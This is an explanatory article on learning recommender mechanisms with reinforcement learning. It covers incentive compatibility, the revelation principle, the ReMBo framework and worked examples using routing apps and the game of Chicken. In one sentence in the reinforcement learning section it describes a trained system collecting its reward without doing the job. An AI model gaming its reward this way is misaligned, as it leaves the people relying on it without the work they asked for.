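# Learning mechanisms with reinforcement learning: policies that turn reported types into recommendations

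## Mechanisms, private types and reinforcement learning

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write the rules of a game when the players have their own goals and know things about themselves that the rule-writer does not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) repeats a common description of it as "inverse game theory". Game theory predicts how people will play a given game, while mechanism design starts from a result and looks for a game that leads to it. Auctions and voting rules are the standard examples. For decades theorists derived such rules by proof. More recently, computer scientists have begun to train them as neural networks that take people's reports and return an outcome, a price or a piece of advice.

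### A routing app as a mechanism

*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) explains its system using the app Waze, where drivers report their destinations and the app returns a route to each of them. The drivers are the players, and whoever writes the app is the designer. A driver's destination is that driver's type, the private information on which the payoffs depend, and the list of all the drivers' destinations is the type profile. Everyone can work out how a traffic jam would affect the payoff of a driver going to the airport, but only the driver knows whether the airport is the destination. The designer has a prior, a probability distribution over destinations, perhaps from past traffic. The mechanism is the rule that turns reported destinations into routes. Welfare is the sum of the players' utilities, which here is the negative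 of total driving time, and a payment would be a toll.

An example with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Two drivers leave the same suburb, each equally likely to be going to the airport or the market. The motorway takes 20 minutes to either place if one driver uses it and 40 if both do. The back road takes 30 minutes to the market and 70 to the airport, whether one or both use it. An app that minimizes total time would give the following advice.

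| Reported destinations | Advice | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | Both take the motorway | 40 and 40 |
| Airport, market | Airport driver takes the motorway, market driver the back road | 20 and 30 |
| Market, market | A coin decides who takes the motorway | 20 and 30 |

A driver who is going to the market and reports this truthfully spends 30 minutes on the road if the other driver is going to the airport and 25 on average if the other is also going to the market, for an overall average of 27.5. A driver who falsely reports "airport" always gets the motorway, which takes 20 minutes when the other driver is going to the market and 40 when the other is going to the airport, an average of 30. Honesty is therefore faster on average, but a driver who knew the other had reported "market" would save five minutes by lying.

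### Incentive compatibility and participation

Economists have two main standards of honesty, and the example meets one of them. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if reporting the truth is best for every player whatever the others report. Write $\theta_i$ for player $i$'s true type, $\theta_i'$ for a false one, $\theta_{-i}$ for the reports of everybody else, $\mathcal{M}$ for the mechanism and $u_i$ for utility. The condition is

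$$u_i(\mathcal{M}(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\;\ge\;u_i(\mathcal{M}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\quad\text{for all } i,\theta_i,\theta_i',\theta_{-i}.$$

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires the same inequality to hold only after averaging both sides over $\theta_{-i}$, assuming the others are honest and their types follow the prior. The routing app passes this test but fails the stricter one. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), point out that the stricter test does not depend on anyone knowing the prior and holds even if other players report irrationally. Mechanisms that pass it often achieve lower welfare, however. In the two-driver example, if four drivers in five were bound for the market, an honest market driver would average 26 minutes and a lying one 24, so the same app would fail the Bayesian test too.

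A toll on anyone who reports the airport would remove the market driver's reason to lie if it were worth more than two minutes. As long as it were worth less than eight, a real airport driver would still do better by paying it than by posing as a market driver. Auction theory usually models payments this way, with utility equal to the value of the outcome minus the price, which economists call quasilinear utility. Conitzer and Sandholm think this assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and in voting, for example, payments would not be politically feasible. Guresti and colleagues rule out payments altogether and accept that, as a result, their mechanisms cannot in general reach the highest welfare while leaving nobody a reason to cheat.

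Even when payments are allowed, keeping both sides honest can mean losing some beneficial trades. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) describes a sale in which the object is worth \$0 or \$80 to the seller and \$20 or \$100 to the buyer, with each party's two values equally likely. If a mediator always proposes the price halfway between the two reported values, a seller who values the object at \$0 expects a profit of \$30 from reporting honestly and \$45 from claiming \$80. Among the plans that treat both sides alike and keep them honest, the one with the most trade still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the two fail to trade when a deal would have helped both.

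Players must also be willing to take part, which is called individual rationality (IR). In an auction, staying out normally means getting nothing and paying nothing, so IR requires that an honest bidder never ends up with a loss. A driver who switches off a routing app, however, still shares the road with those who follow it. Guresti and colleagues therefore compare taking part with the best a player could do by keeping its type private and responding to the advice that everyone else receives. If the odds are again even and the app sends the remaining driver by the motorway whenever the other opts out, the driver who opts out needs 30 minutes to reach the market or 40 to reach the airport. Taking part reduces these times to averages of 27.5 and 30 minutes, so both types join.

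### The revelation principle, with and without advice

The revelation principle states that if players reach a result in an equilibrium of any mechanism, even one under which they lie, a designer can reach the same result with a mechanism that asks for types directly and makes honesty an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The designer can therefore search only among honest mechanisms without missing a better result.

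The proof is by construction. Suppose drivers going to the market have learned that entering "airport" in an existing app works best for them. A new app asks for their true destination, enters "airport" in the old app for them, and passes back the route. Conitzer and Sandholm describe the added part as an "interface layer" between the player and the original mechanism. Lying to this layer cannot help a driver, because it could only make the layer submit a different entry from the one the driver had already found to be best. If the original rule is $y$ and the equilibrium strategies are $m^*$, the new rule is $y(m^*(\theta))$, and the inequality that made $m^*$ an equilibrium also makes honesty one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into the terms of reinforcement learning, describes this step as folding the equilibrium strategies into the mechanism.

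The mechanisms described so far impose an outcome, but a routing app can only advise a driver, who may turn the other way. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) lists route guidance among the settings where a platform can only suggest an action and see whether the user follows it. Myerson extended the revelation principle to such cases in 1982. In his model, a mediator collects a confidential report from each player and then recommends an action to each. Players may lie in their reports and disobey the recommendations. Economists call the reporting problem adverse selection and the problem of hidden actions moral hazard. Under the extended principle, any equilibrium of any institution has an equivalent plan in which every player is honest and obedient. The mediator works out what each player would have reported to the original institution, what it would have done with those reports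 and how each player would then have acted, and recommends that action.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, restate the condition for a single player. Let $x$ be whatever the designer controls outright, such as the timing of traffic lights, let $a$ be the recommended action, and let $\mu(x,a\mid\theta)$ be the probability of that pair after a report of $\theta$. Honest and obedient play is optimal if

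$$\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a\mid\theta)\,u(x,a,\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a\mid\theta')\,\max_{a'}u(x,a',\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'.$$

The maximum on the right distinguishes this constraint from ordinary truthfulness. A player who falsely reports $\theta'$ can see the resulting recommendation and then choose the best action for themselves, even if it isn't the one meant for $\theta'$. A driver might name a hospital so that the app sends other cars elsewhere, then ignore the route to the hospital and drive to work on the emptied road. A designer who checks honesty and obedience separately can miss this double deviation. When there are finitely many types and actions, the designer can find the best plan that satisfies the constraint by solving a linear program.

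A mediator can raise players' payoffs through advice alone, even when the players have no private types. Myerson gives an example in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, based on one by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two players each choose, in effect, to push ahead or yield. If one pushes and the other yields, they get 5 and 1 respectively. If both yield, they get 4 each, and if both push, they get nothing. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they average 2.5 each. If a public coin toss decides who pushes, they average 3. A mediator can raise the average to 3.33 by picking with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, then privately telling each player only that player's own part. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will push or yield, and so has nothing to gain from pushing. If the mediator announced both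 parts, a player who heard that both were to yield would push instead.

The revelation principle has limits that matter in deployment. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare stress that the designer must be able to commit to using the reports only as announced. The principle also guarantees only that honest reporting is one equilibrium. There may be others in which players lie and do better, and they may settle on one of those instead.

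### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use rewards to learn how to make a sequence of decisions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the standard terms, which can be illustrated with a driver crossing a city. The state $s$ is the situation at a given moment, such as the junction the car has reached and how full the nearby roads are. The action $a$ is the road to take next. The reward $r$ is a number received after each action, here the negative of the minutes the action took. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Unlike a fixed route, it covers what to do if a bridge is jammed.

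Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function is the expected total reward from a state onwards under the policy,

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. If $Q$ is −20 for the motorway and −30 for the back road, the motorway is the better turn. For incentives the comparison of the two functions is what counts: $Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$ is the amount a player would gain by departing from the policy once, at this point, and following it from then on.

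One group of methods learns $Q$ and reads the policy off it. Q-learning starts from a guess and, after every move from $s$ to a new state $s'$, shifts the guess a small step $\eta$ towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if high returns followed them. They can handle continuous actions, and for many common kinds of policy they provably reach a local optimum, whereas Q-learning can diverge when it uses an approximation instead of an exact table. However, their gradient estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next. Actor-critic methods reduce this variance by training a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor).

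A table with one entry for every state would be too large for a city full of cars, so in practice a neural network approximates $Q$, $V$ or $\pi$. Here, a neural network means a parametric function that transforms input numbers into output numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. The weights are its parameters, written $\phi$. Gradient descent trains them by computing how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss with a usable derivative with respect to $\phi$.

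*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a familiar failure of reinforcement learning in the terms of mechanism design. If a programmer writes a reward function and the trained system collects the reward without doing the job, then in those terms the programmer has written a mechanism that is not incentive compatible.

### From computed mechanisms to learned ones

In classical theory, researchers look for one mechanism that works across a broad class of problems. In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed computing a new mechanism for each problem, an approach that became known as automated mechanism design. The input is the number of players, their possible types and the prior, and the output is the best mechanism that gives nobody a reason to lie. Because the mechanism only has to work for the given types, a good one can sometimes exist even when theorems rule out a good mechanism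 for all preferences. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism without payments is NP-complete even with two players, so no efficient general method is known. If the mechanism may randomize, linear programming solves the problem efficiently for any fixed number of players. In a small example of theirs, randomizing also raises expected welfare from 5 to 5.5.

Linear programs need a finite list of types and soon grow too large. *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field turned to learning from samples instead. One line of work chose auctions from restricted families, with statistical guarantees. Dütting and colleagues began another, which they named differentiable economics. It represents the whole auction as a neural network from bids to allocations and prices, and trains the network by gradient descent. Their best-known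 network, RegretNet, is penalized during training for whatever a bidder could gain by lying.

Reinforcement learning entered mechanism design through industry. Tang's *Reinforcement mechanism design* (2017) considers platforms that run auctions or rankings hundreds of times a second, with participants who are not fully rational and whose circumstances change. The designer is the agent. The state is the record of past bids and results, an action is a new setting of the mechanism's parameters, such as the reserve price below which the platform will not sell, and the reward is the revenue that follows. Tang applied the scheme to search advertising at Baidu and to the ranking of sellers at Taobao, and in experiments it outperformed the mechanisms those companies were using. The scheme does not guarantee that bidders will be honest. By October 2026, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues had a deep reinforcement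 learning mechanism with that guarantee for requests that arrive over time, described in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*. Their network ensures that reporting a higher value never lowers a request's chance of being accepted, and an accepted player pays the lowest value that would still have been accepted.

Guresti and colleagues put reinforcement learning in a different place. In Tang's scheme the policy belongs to the designer and selects tomorrow's rules from yesterday's data. In theirs the mechanism is itself a policy, or rather a function that produces policies. They call it a meta-policy: it takes a type profile $\theta$ as input and returns a policy for every player,

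$$\mathcal{M}_\phi:\Theta\to\Pi,\qquad \mathcal{M}_\phi(\theta)=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n),$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of type profiles and $\Pi$ the set of policy profiles. For the routing app this means that the drivers enter their destinations once, and each receives a complete rule for which road to take in whatever traffic arises. A driver's utility from a profile of policies is then that driver's value function averaged over starting states, so the tools that estimate $V$ and $Q$ can also estimate welfare and the gain from cheating. Training changes only the parameters $\phi$ of the map from reports to policies. The roads, the prior over destinations and the drivers' own payoffs stay fixed.

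## A mechanism as a policy that takes reported types

To train a meta-policy, a designer needs a precise game for the policies to act in and a measure of how much a player could gain by cheating. Guresti and colleagues provided both in May 2025 with ReMBo, a framework for recommender mechanisms in Bayesian stochastic games. Some of its definitions are stricter than the standard ones and some are looser. A game of Chicken small enough to solve by hand shows the effect of these differences.

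### The game and the order of events

A stochastic game extends the setting of reinforcement learning to several players. In each state every player picks an action, the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward of its own. The game is Bayesian if rewards depend on private types. In ReMBo, player $i$'s reward $r_i(s,a;\theta_i)$ depends on the state, on everybody's actions and on that player's own type, but not on the types of the others. Another driver's destination matters to you only through the roads that driver takes. Each player has finitely many actions and types, while the state may be a vector of continuous numbers. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the utility of player $i$ from a profile of policies $\pi$ is

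$$U_i(\pi,\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t;\theta_i)\Big],$$

where the first state comes from a known distribution and the policies supply the actions.

The designer needs only a simulator, not a formula for this utility. The simulator is a program that takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state and the rewards. This is less than the complete payoff table that a linear program requires, but the designer must still know how each type values what happens. Later work drops this requirement. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, the moderator knows only which actions are available and infers the payoffs from whether people follow its suggestions. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) adds payments to the recommendations to steer players towards the mediator's preferred equilibrium, while the average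 payment shrinks towards zero.

Players report their types and receive policies once, then play the whole game without further advice from the designer. Mediators for extensive-form games, which are games written out as trees of moves, can instead reveal their advice one move at a time, so players don't see advice for situations that haven't arisen. A ReMBo player already has the complete plan when deciding whether to depart from it. Because there are no payments, the advice must also provide the players' entire incentive to report honestly.

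### Why the advice is public, stationary and deterministic

All players see the whole profile of recommended policies. Guresti and colleagues chose this so that the mechanism would not depend on secrecy. In Myerson's example, a single leak would undo the mediator's advice. Making the advice public removes that risk, but it also gives more information to a player who wants to cheat.

The policies are Markov stationary, which means that they depend on the current state and not on the history of play or the time. This makes them much simpler to run than policies that track the full history. Guresti and colleagues add that stochastic games always have equilibria of this kind. That is true of discounted games with finitely many states, and Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, credit the proofs to Fink and Takahashi. But ReMBo allows continuous states,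 and *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) reports that such an equilibrium may not exist with more general state spaces. If the horizon is finite, the best action also often depends on how much time is left, which the designer can account for by including the time in the state.

Even where the existence theorem applies, it allows players to randomize, and ReMBo does not. Guresti and colleagues concede that this is limiting in general, but they prefer deterministic policies because faulty random-number generation can cause subtle errors. They also argue that the restriction matters less in large games, partly on the basis of a result whose condition they reverse. They write that if no two payoffs are equal, players in large games who take turns switching to a best response will almost certainly reach a deterministic equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria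 and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) proved this for games in which ties occur with a small positive probability, and in which players have two actions each and independently drawn random payoffs. Without ties, the number of deterministic equilibria in these games approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows, so about 37% of large games have none. The restriction is safer in one-shot congestion games, which include standard models of traffic, because taking turns in this way always leads to a deterministic equilibrium.

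### Measuring the gain from cheating

Write $\mathcal{M}^n$ for the mechanism when all $n$ players report, $\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}$ for the policies it gives to everyone except $i$, and $\theta=(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$ for the true types. ReMBo defines player $i$'s gain from cheating as

$$G_i^{\mathrm{IC}}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\theta_i',\,\pi_i'}U_i\big(\pi_i',\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big].$$

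The first term is the most the player could get by submitting any report $\theta_i'$ and then following any policy $\pi_i'$, while the others obey the policies that this report produces for them. It therefore includes double deviations, in which the player both misreports and disobeys. The second term is the player's utility from honest and obedient play.

In the two-driver app from the previous section, the incentive to lie depends on whether drivers see each other's advice. A driver going to the market averages 27.5 minutes by being honest and 30 by reporting "airport" and following the advice. If the app publishes all its advice, a liar who sees that the other driver also has the motorway can switch to the back road, which takes 30 minutes instead of 40. In the other case the liar's journey takes 20 minutes, so lying now averages 25 minutes and is faster than honesty. If the app shows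 each driver only their own route, the liar cannot tell the two cases apart. Either road then takes the liar 30 minutes on average, so honesty is again faster.

The position of the maximum is also important. Ordinary Bayesian incentive compatibility makes players choose their report before they know anything about the others' types. With public advice, the gain for a player of type $\theta_i$ would be

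$$\max_{\theta_i'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}U_i\big(\pi_i',\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[U_i\big(\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big].$$

The choice of $\pi_i'$ belongs inside the expectation because the player sees everybody's policy before acting. ReMBo also puts the choice of the lie inside the expectation, as if the player already knew all the types when reporting. The average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of an average, so ReMBo's figure is at least as large as the ordinary one.

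If $G_i^{\mathrm{IC}}$ is zero for every player, honesty and obedience are best at every type profile that can occur. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, call this an ex-post equilibrium, and it remains one if the type probabilities change. A small positive value is a weaker guarantee because it also averages over the player's own types. A type that occurs once in a hundred cases could gain up to a hundred times that value.

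### The optimization problem

Participation needs a further definition, since the mechanism must do something if one player sends no report. ReMBo has a second mechanism for this case, $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$, which takes the reports of the other $n-1$ players and gives each of them a policy. The gain from opting out is

$$G_i^{\mathrm{IR}}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}U_i\big(\pi_i',\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big].$$

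The designer would like to solve

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_i U_i\big(\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_i^{\mathrm{IC}}\le\epsilon_1,\;\;G_i^{\mathrm{IR}}\le\epsilon_2\quad\text{for all } i.$$

Guresti and colleagues state as a theorem that under any solution, taking part, reporting honestly and obeying form an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than the larger of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ by deviating. This holds for a player who decides whether to join before learning its type, but it can fail for one who decides afterwards. The gain from cheating is never negative, since honesty is always among the options, but the gain from opting out can be negative, so gains and losses can cancel when averaged over types. If one type would gain 10 by leaving and an equally likely type would lose 10, the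 average is zero and the constraint holds, even though the player would rather leave half of the time.

A designer who fixes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ in advance may also be asking for the impossible. ReMBo therefore replaces the constraints with penalties, in what is known as a Lagrangian relaxation:

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_i U_i\big(\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]-\lambda_1\sum_i G_i^{\mathrm{IC}}-\lambda_2\sum_i G_i^{\mathrm{IR}}.$$

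The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much welfare the objective trades for a reduction in players' gains from deviating. This problem always yields a policy, but the designer can learn how large the remaining gains are only by measuring them afterwards. Because the penalties are sums, the totals can also obscure one player's strong incentive to deviate when the other players' incentives are weak.

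### One round of Chicken

Chicken is the game of pushing ahead or yielding that Myerson used. Guresti and colleagues give each player one of two types, with these payoffs:

| Own action, other's action | Risk-averse player | Risk-taking player |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, Chicken | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken, Dare | 1 | 0 |
| Dare, Chicken | 3 | 3 |
| Dare, Dare | 0 | 1 |

A risk-taker does better to dare, whatever the other player does. A risk-averse player would rather dare if the other yields and yield if the other dares. Two risk-averse players therefore face the game of Chicken, although Guresti and colleagues write that two risk-takers do. The players repeat the game in their experiments, but no state changes between rounds, so a stationary policy plays the same action every time. One round is therefore enough to work out the incentives, and no such policy can contain a threat such as "if you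 dare today, I will dare tomorrow".

Suppose the two types are equally likely. A natural recommender advises risk-takers to dare and a risk-averse player to yield to a risk-taker. If both are risk-averse, it advises player 1 to dare.

| Types of players 1 and 2 | Advice | Payoffs | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, risk-averse | Dare, Chicken | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Risk-averse, risk-taking | Chicken, Dare | 1 and 3 | 4 |
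| Risk-taking, risk-averse | Dare, Chicken | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Risk-taking, risk-taking | Dare, Dare | 1 and 1 | 3 |

If the reports are honest, nobody gains by disobeying. Average welfare is 3.5, compared with 3.75 if the designer could dictate the players' actions, which economists call the first-best. The difference comes from pairs of risk-takers. To reach the first-best, one of them would have to yield and get nothing, and no risk-taker would follow that advice. So no recommender that the players obey can do better than 3.5.

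A risk-averse player 2 can gain by lying about their type. Reporting truthfully always gives this player 1. If they claim to be a risk-taker and player 1 is risk-averse, the mechanism advises player 1 to yield, and player 2 dares and gets 3. If player 1 really is a risk-taker, the mechanism advises both to dare, and player 2 gets 0 by obeying. Lying and then obeying therefore gives 1.5 on average. But in the second case player 2 can see that player 1 is going to dare, and can yield instead for a payoff of 1. This double deviation, lying and then disobeying, raises the average to 2. A designer who tested only lies followed by obedience would find a gain of 0.5 for this type, when the full gain is 1.

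No public recommender can fix this, even one that randomizes. Obedient risk-takers always dare, so a risk-averse player who faces one must yield and gets 1. A risk-averse player who poses as a risk-taker also gets 1 against a risk-taker, by ignoring the advice and yielding, but gets 3 against a risk-averse opponent. For honesty to be as good, both players would therefore need to get 3 when both are risk-averse and report honestly, but their payoffs never add up to more than 4. The argument holds for any odds of the two types, as long as a player has some chance of meeting a risk-averse opponent.

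Charging player 2 a fee of exactly 1 for reporting "risk-taking" would solve the problem. A risk-averse player 2 would no longer gain by lying, and a real risk-taker would still have no reason to pose as risk-averse. Without payments, the designer can only choose how much lying to tolerate, by setting the weight $\lambda_1$. The table compares three deterministic public rules, leaving participation aside.

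| Rule | Average welfare | Sum of both players' gains from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| The recommender described above | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 always dares, player 2 dares only if risk-taking | 2.75 | 0.25 |

When $\lambda_1$ is below one third, the penalized objective is highest for the first-best rule, under which players would both lie about their types and disobey their recommendations. Between one third and 3, it is highest for the recommender described above. Above 3, it is highest for the last rule, where nobody gains by lying but a risk-averse player 1 is supposed to collide with every risk-taker. Moving to this last rule lowers welfare by 0.75 and still leaves some gain from cheating, since no deterministic public rule has a total gain below 0.25.

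### What private advice changes

Suppose the recommender now tells risk-averse players to yield and risk-takers to dare, and shows each player only their own advice. A risk-averse player who yields gets 2 against another risk-averse player and 1 against a risk-taker, or 1.5 on average. Daring would get them 3 or 0, also 1.5 on average. A player therefore gains nothing by disobeying. Lying does not help either, because a player's report does not affect the other's advice. The rule is Bayesian incentive compatible, and its average welfare is again 3.5.

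The example is finely balanced, because a risk-averse player would prefer to dare if fewer than half of all players were risk-takers. The recommender also contributes very little, since the same behavior would be an equilibrium without a mediator. The advantage over public advice comes entirely from what the players don't know. If two risk-averse players learned that both had been told to yield, each would want to dare, which is the weakness Guresti and colleagues wanted to avoid.

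On their measure, the private rule looks no better than the public one. Under their formula, a risk-averse player knows when the other is also risk-averse, and can dare for a payoff of 3 instead of yielding for 2. This gain of 1 occurs in one type profile in four, so each player scores 0.25 and the total is 0.5. The public recommender has the same total, even though players would follow the private rule and misreport their types to the public one. A positive score for private advice may therefore result from crediting players with knowledge they don't have.

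For private advice, the ordinary definition has the player choose a lie and a way of reacting to the advice without knowing the others' types. Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2023), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, use it to study a platform that sells recommendations to competing firms. Each firm's best action is a linear function of its rivals' actions, of the state of the market and of its own type, which enters with a coefficient $t$. The best double deviation then has a simple form. A firm of type $\theta_i$ that reports $\theta_i'$ and receives the recommendation $a_i$ should choose

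$$a_i'=a_i+t(\theta_i-\theta_i').$$

The recommendation already reflects everything a firm could infer from it about its rivals and the market, so a firm that misreports its type only has to correct for the false report. Suppose firms compete on quantity, each firm's type is its cost of producing a unit, and $t=-1$. A firm with a cost of 10 might report 8 so that the platform advises its rivals to produce less, and then produce 2 units fewer than the platform recommends.

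To prevent such lies, the platform needs fees that depend on what a firm reports. For symmetric mechanisms with normally distributed recommendations, Bonatti and colleagues prove that without such fees, a firm's report must be uncorrelated with its rivals' actions. Without the fees, the platform can therefore pass on information about the market but not about the other firms. The private rule in Chicken has the same property.

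Kearns and colleagues explain why a mediator must do more than compute an equilibrium from the reports. A false report makes the mediator solve the wrong game, and the liar may prefer the equilibrium of that game. This happens with the public recommender in Chicken, where a player can gain by lying even though the advice is an equilibrium for every pair of reported types. Large games make it possible to avoid this problem, because one person's report need not affect anyone else much.

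Their remedy comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. The mediator adds noise to its calculations so that one player's report can change the probability of any set of suggestions to the *other* players by at most a factor of $e^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is small. The player's own suggestion may depend on the report as strongly as necessary. Suppose the suggestions are always an equilibrium to within $\eta$ and no payoff exceeds $U$. A player who lies barely changes the others' behaviour, and the suggestion for an honest report was already within $\eta$ of the best response to that behaviour. The player can therefore gain at most about $\eta+U\kappa$ by both lying and disobeying.

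For congestion games in which each driver has only a small effect on the others, Kearns and colleagues construct a mediator that achieves this without knowing the prior. The possible gain shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of players, so halving it takes sixteen times as many drivers. The guarantee could be useful for a city's routing app, but it is weak for groups of 10 to 30, the size of the traffic games on which Guresti and colleagues tested ReMBo.

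### Punishing a player who opts out

The recommender learns whether a player has opted out before it issues any policies, so it can respond. Suppose player 2 in Chicken opts out, and the recommender tells player 1 to yield if risk-averse and dare if risk-taking. A risk-averse player 2 could then dare against a risk-averse opponent and get 3 instead of the 1 that the public recommender offers. Averaged over all type profiles, the gain from opting out is 0.5. If the recommender instead tells player 1 to always dare, player 2 can get no more than 1 after opting out. No type then gains by opting out, and a risk-taker loses 1 on average.

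Optimization leads towards this second rule. The policies in $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$ affect the objective only through the penalty for opting out, so the best choice is whatever minimizes the absent player's highest attainable payoff. Guresti and colleagues point out that the mechanism therefore learns to punish the absent player as hard as it can. Theorists of repeated games use the same device to deter players from deviating. ReMBo cannot similarly punish a player who reports a false type and then disobeys, because the designer has withdrawn by then. In Chicken, a risk-averse player 2 averages 1 by staying out and 2 by joining and cheating, so the punishment deters opting out but not dishonesty.

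The punishment can also hurt the player who has to deliver it. Suppose player 1 is risk-averse, player 2 has opted out and the game lasts many rounds. Player 1 follows the advice and dares. A risk-averse player 2 who expected this would yield, so if player 2 also dares, player 1 can conclude that player 2 is a risk-taker who will keep daring. Player 1 would then get nothing in each later round by continuing the punishment, but 1 by yielding. But if player 1 yields after the first collision, the threat no longer deters a risk-averse player 2, who could opt out, dare once as a bluff and then collect 3 per round instead of 1 against a risk-averse player 1.

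An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players would still want to follow their strategies from every point in the game, including points the equilibrium never reaches. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium generally isn't subgame perfect. They defend the weaker standard by arguing that players would receive their policies as computer code, which is hard to modify and retrain during the game. This is plausible for a car already on the road. But the remaining players could notice the absence as soon as they receive their policies, before play begins, and the obedience requirement already assumes that a player can replace the recommended policy with a better one.

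Kearns and colleagues use no threats to discourage players from opting out. A missing report, like any other change in one player's input, leaves their mediator's advice to everyone else almost the same. A driver who stops using a navigation app, for example, faces nearly the same traffic but loses a route suggestion that was close to the best response to that traffic.

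## Why incentive constraints are hard to differentiate

To train a recommender by gradient descent, the designer must know how a small change in the parameters $\phi$ affects each player's gain from cheating. That gain is hard to differentiate because it comes from a search over lies and strategies. The payoffs in that search also depend on discrete choices, such as which road a driver takes, which do not change smoothly with $\phi$.

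### The gradient of a maximum

Let a deviation $d$ be a report together with a policy for acting after the advice arrives. Let $g(\phi,d)$ be what a player gains from it compared with honest, obedient play. The gain from cheating is then

$$G(\phi)=\max_d\,g(\phi,d).$$

A change in $\phi$ alters the payoff from the current best deviation $d^*$, and it may also change which deviation is best. The envelope theorem says that the designer can ignore the change in $d^*$:

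$$\nabla G(\phi)=\nabla_\phi\,g(\phi,d)\Big|_{d=d^*}.$$

The formula follows from comparing $G$ with the payoff from sticking with $d^*$. If the parameters move to $\phi'$, that payoff is $g(\phi',d^*)$, which cannot exceed $G(\phi')$ and equals it at $\phi'=\phi$. The difference $G(\phi')-g(\phi',d^*)$ therefore has its minimum at $\phi$, so its slope there, if it has one, is zero. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds wherever $G$ has a derivative, whatever set the player chooses from. It therefore works for a finite list of types and deterministic policies, even though a player cannot vary a lie continuously in that setting.

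In the game of Chicken, for example, a risk-averse player 2 who doesn't know player 1's type gains 1 on average by lying and then disobeying when there is no fee. If player 2 must pay a fee of $f$ to report "risk-taking", the gain is $1-f$ as long as $f$ is below 1, so its slope is −1. The designer can get this slope from the liar's payment alone, without working out how a higher fee would change the liar's plan.

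The shortcut works because the penalty depends only on what the best deviation is worth to the player who chooses it. If a designer cares about how players respond, such as how much they trade, the designer has to differentiate that response as well.

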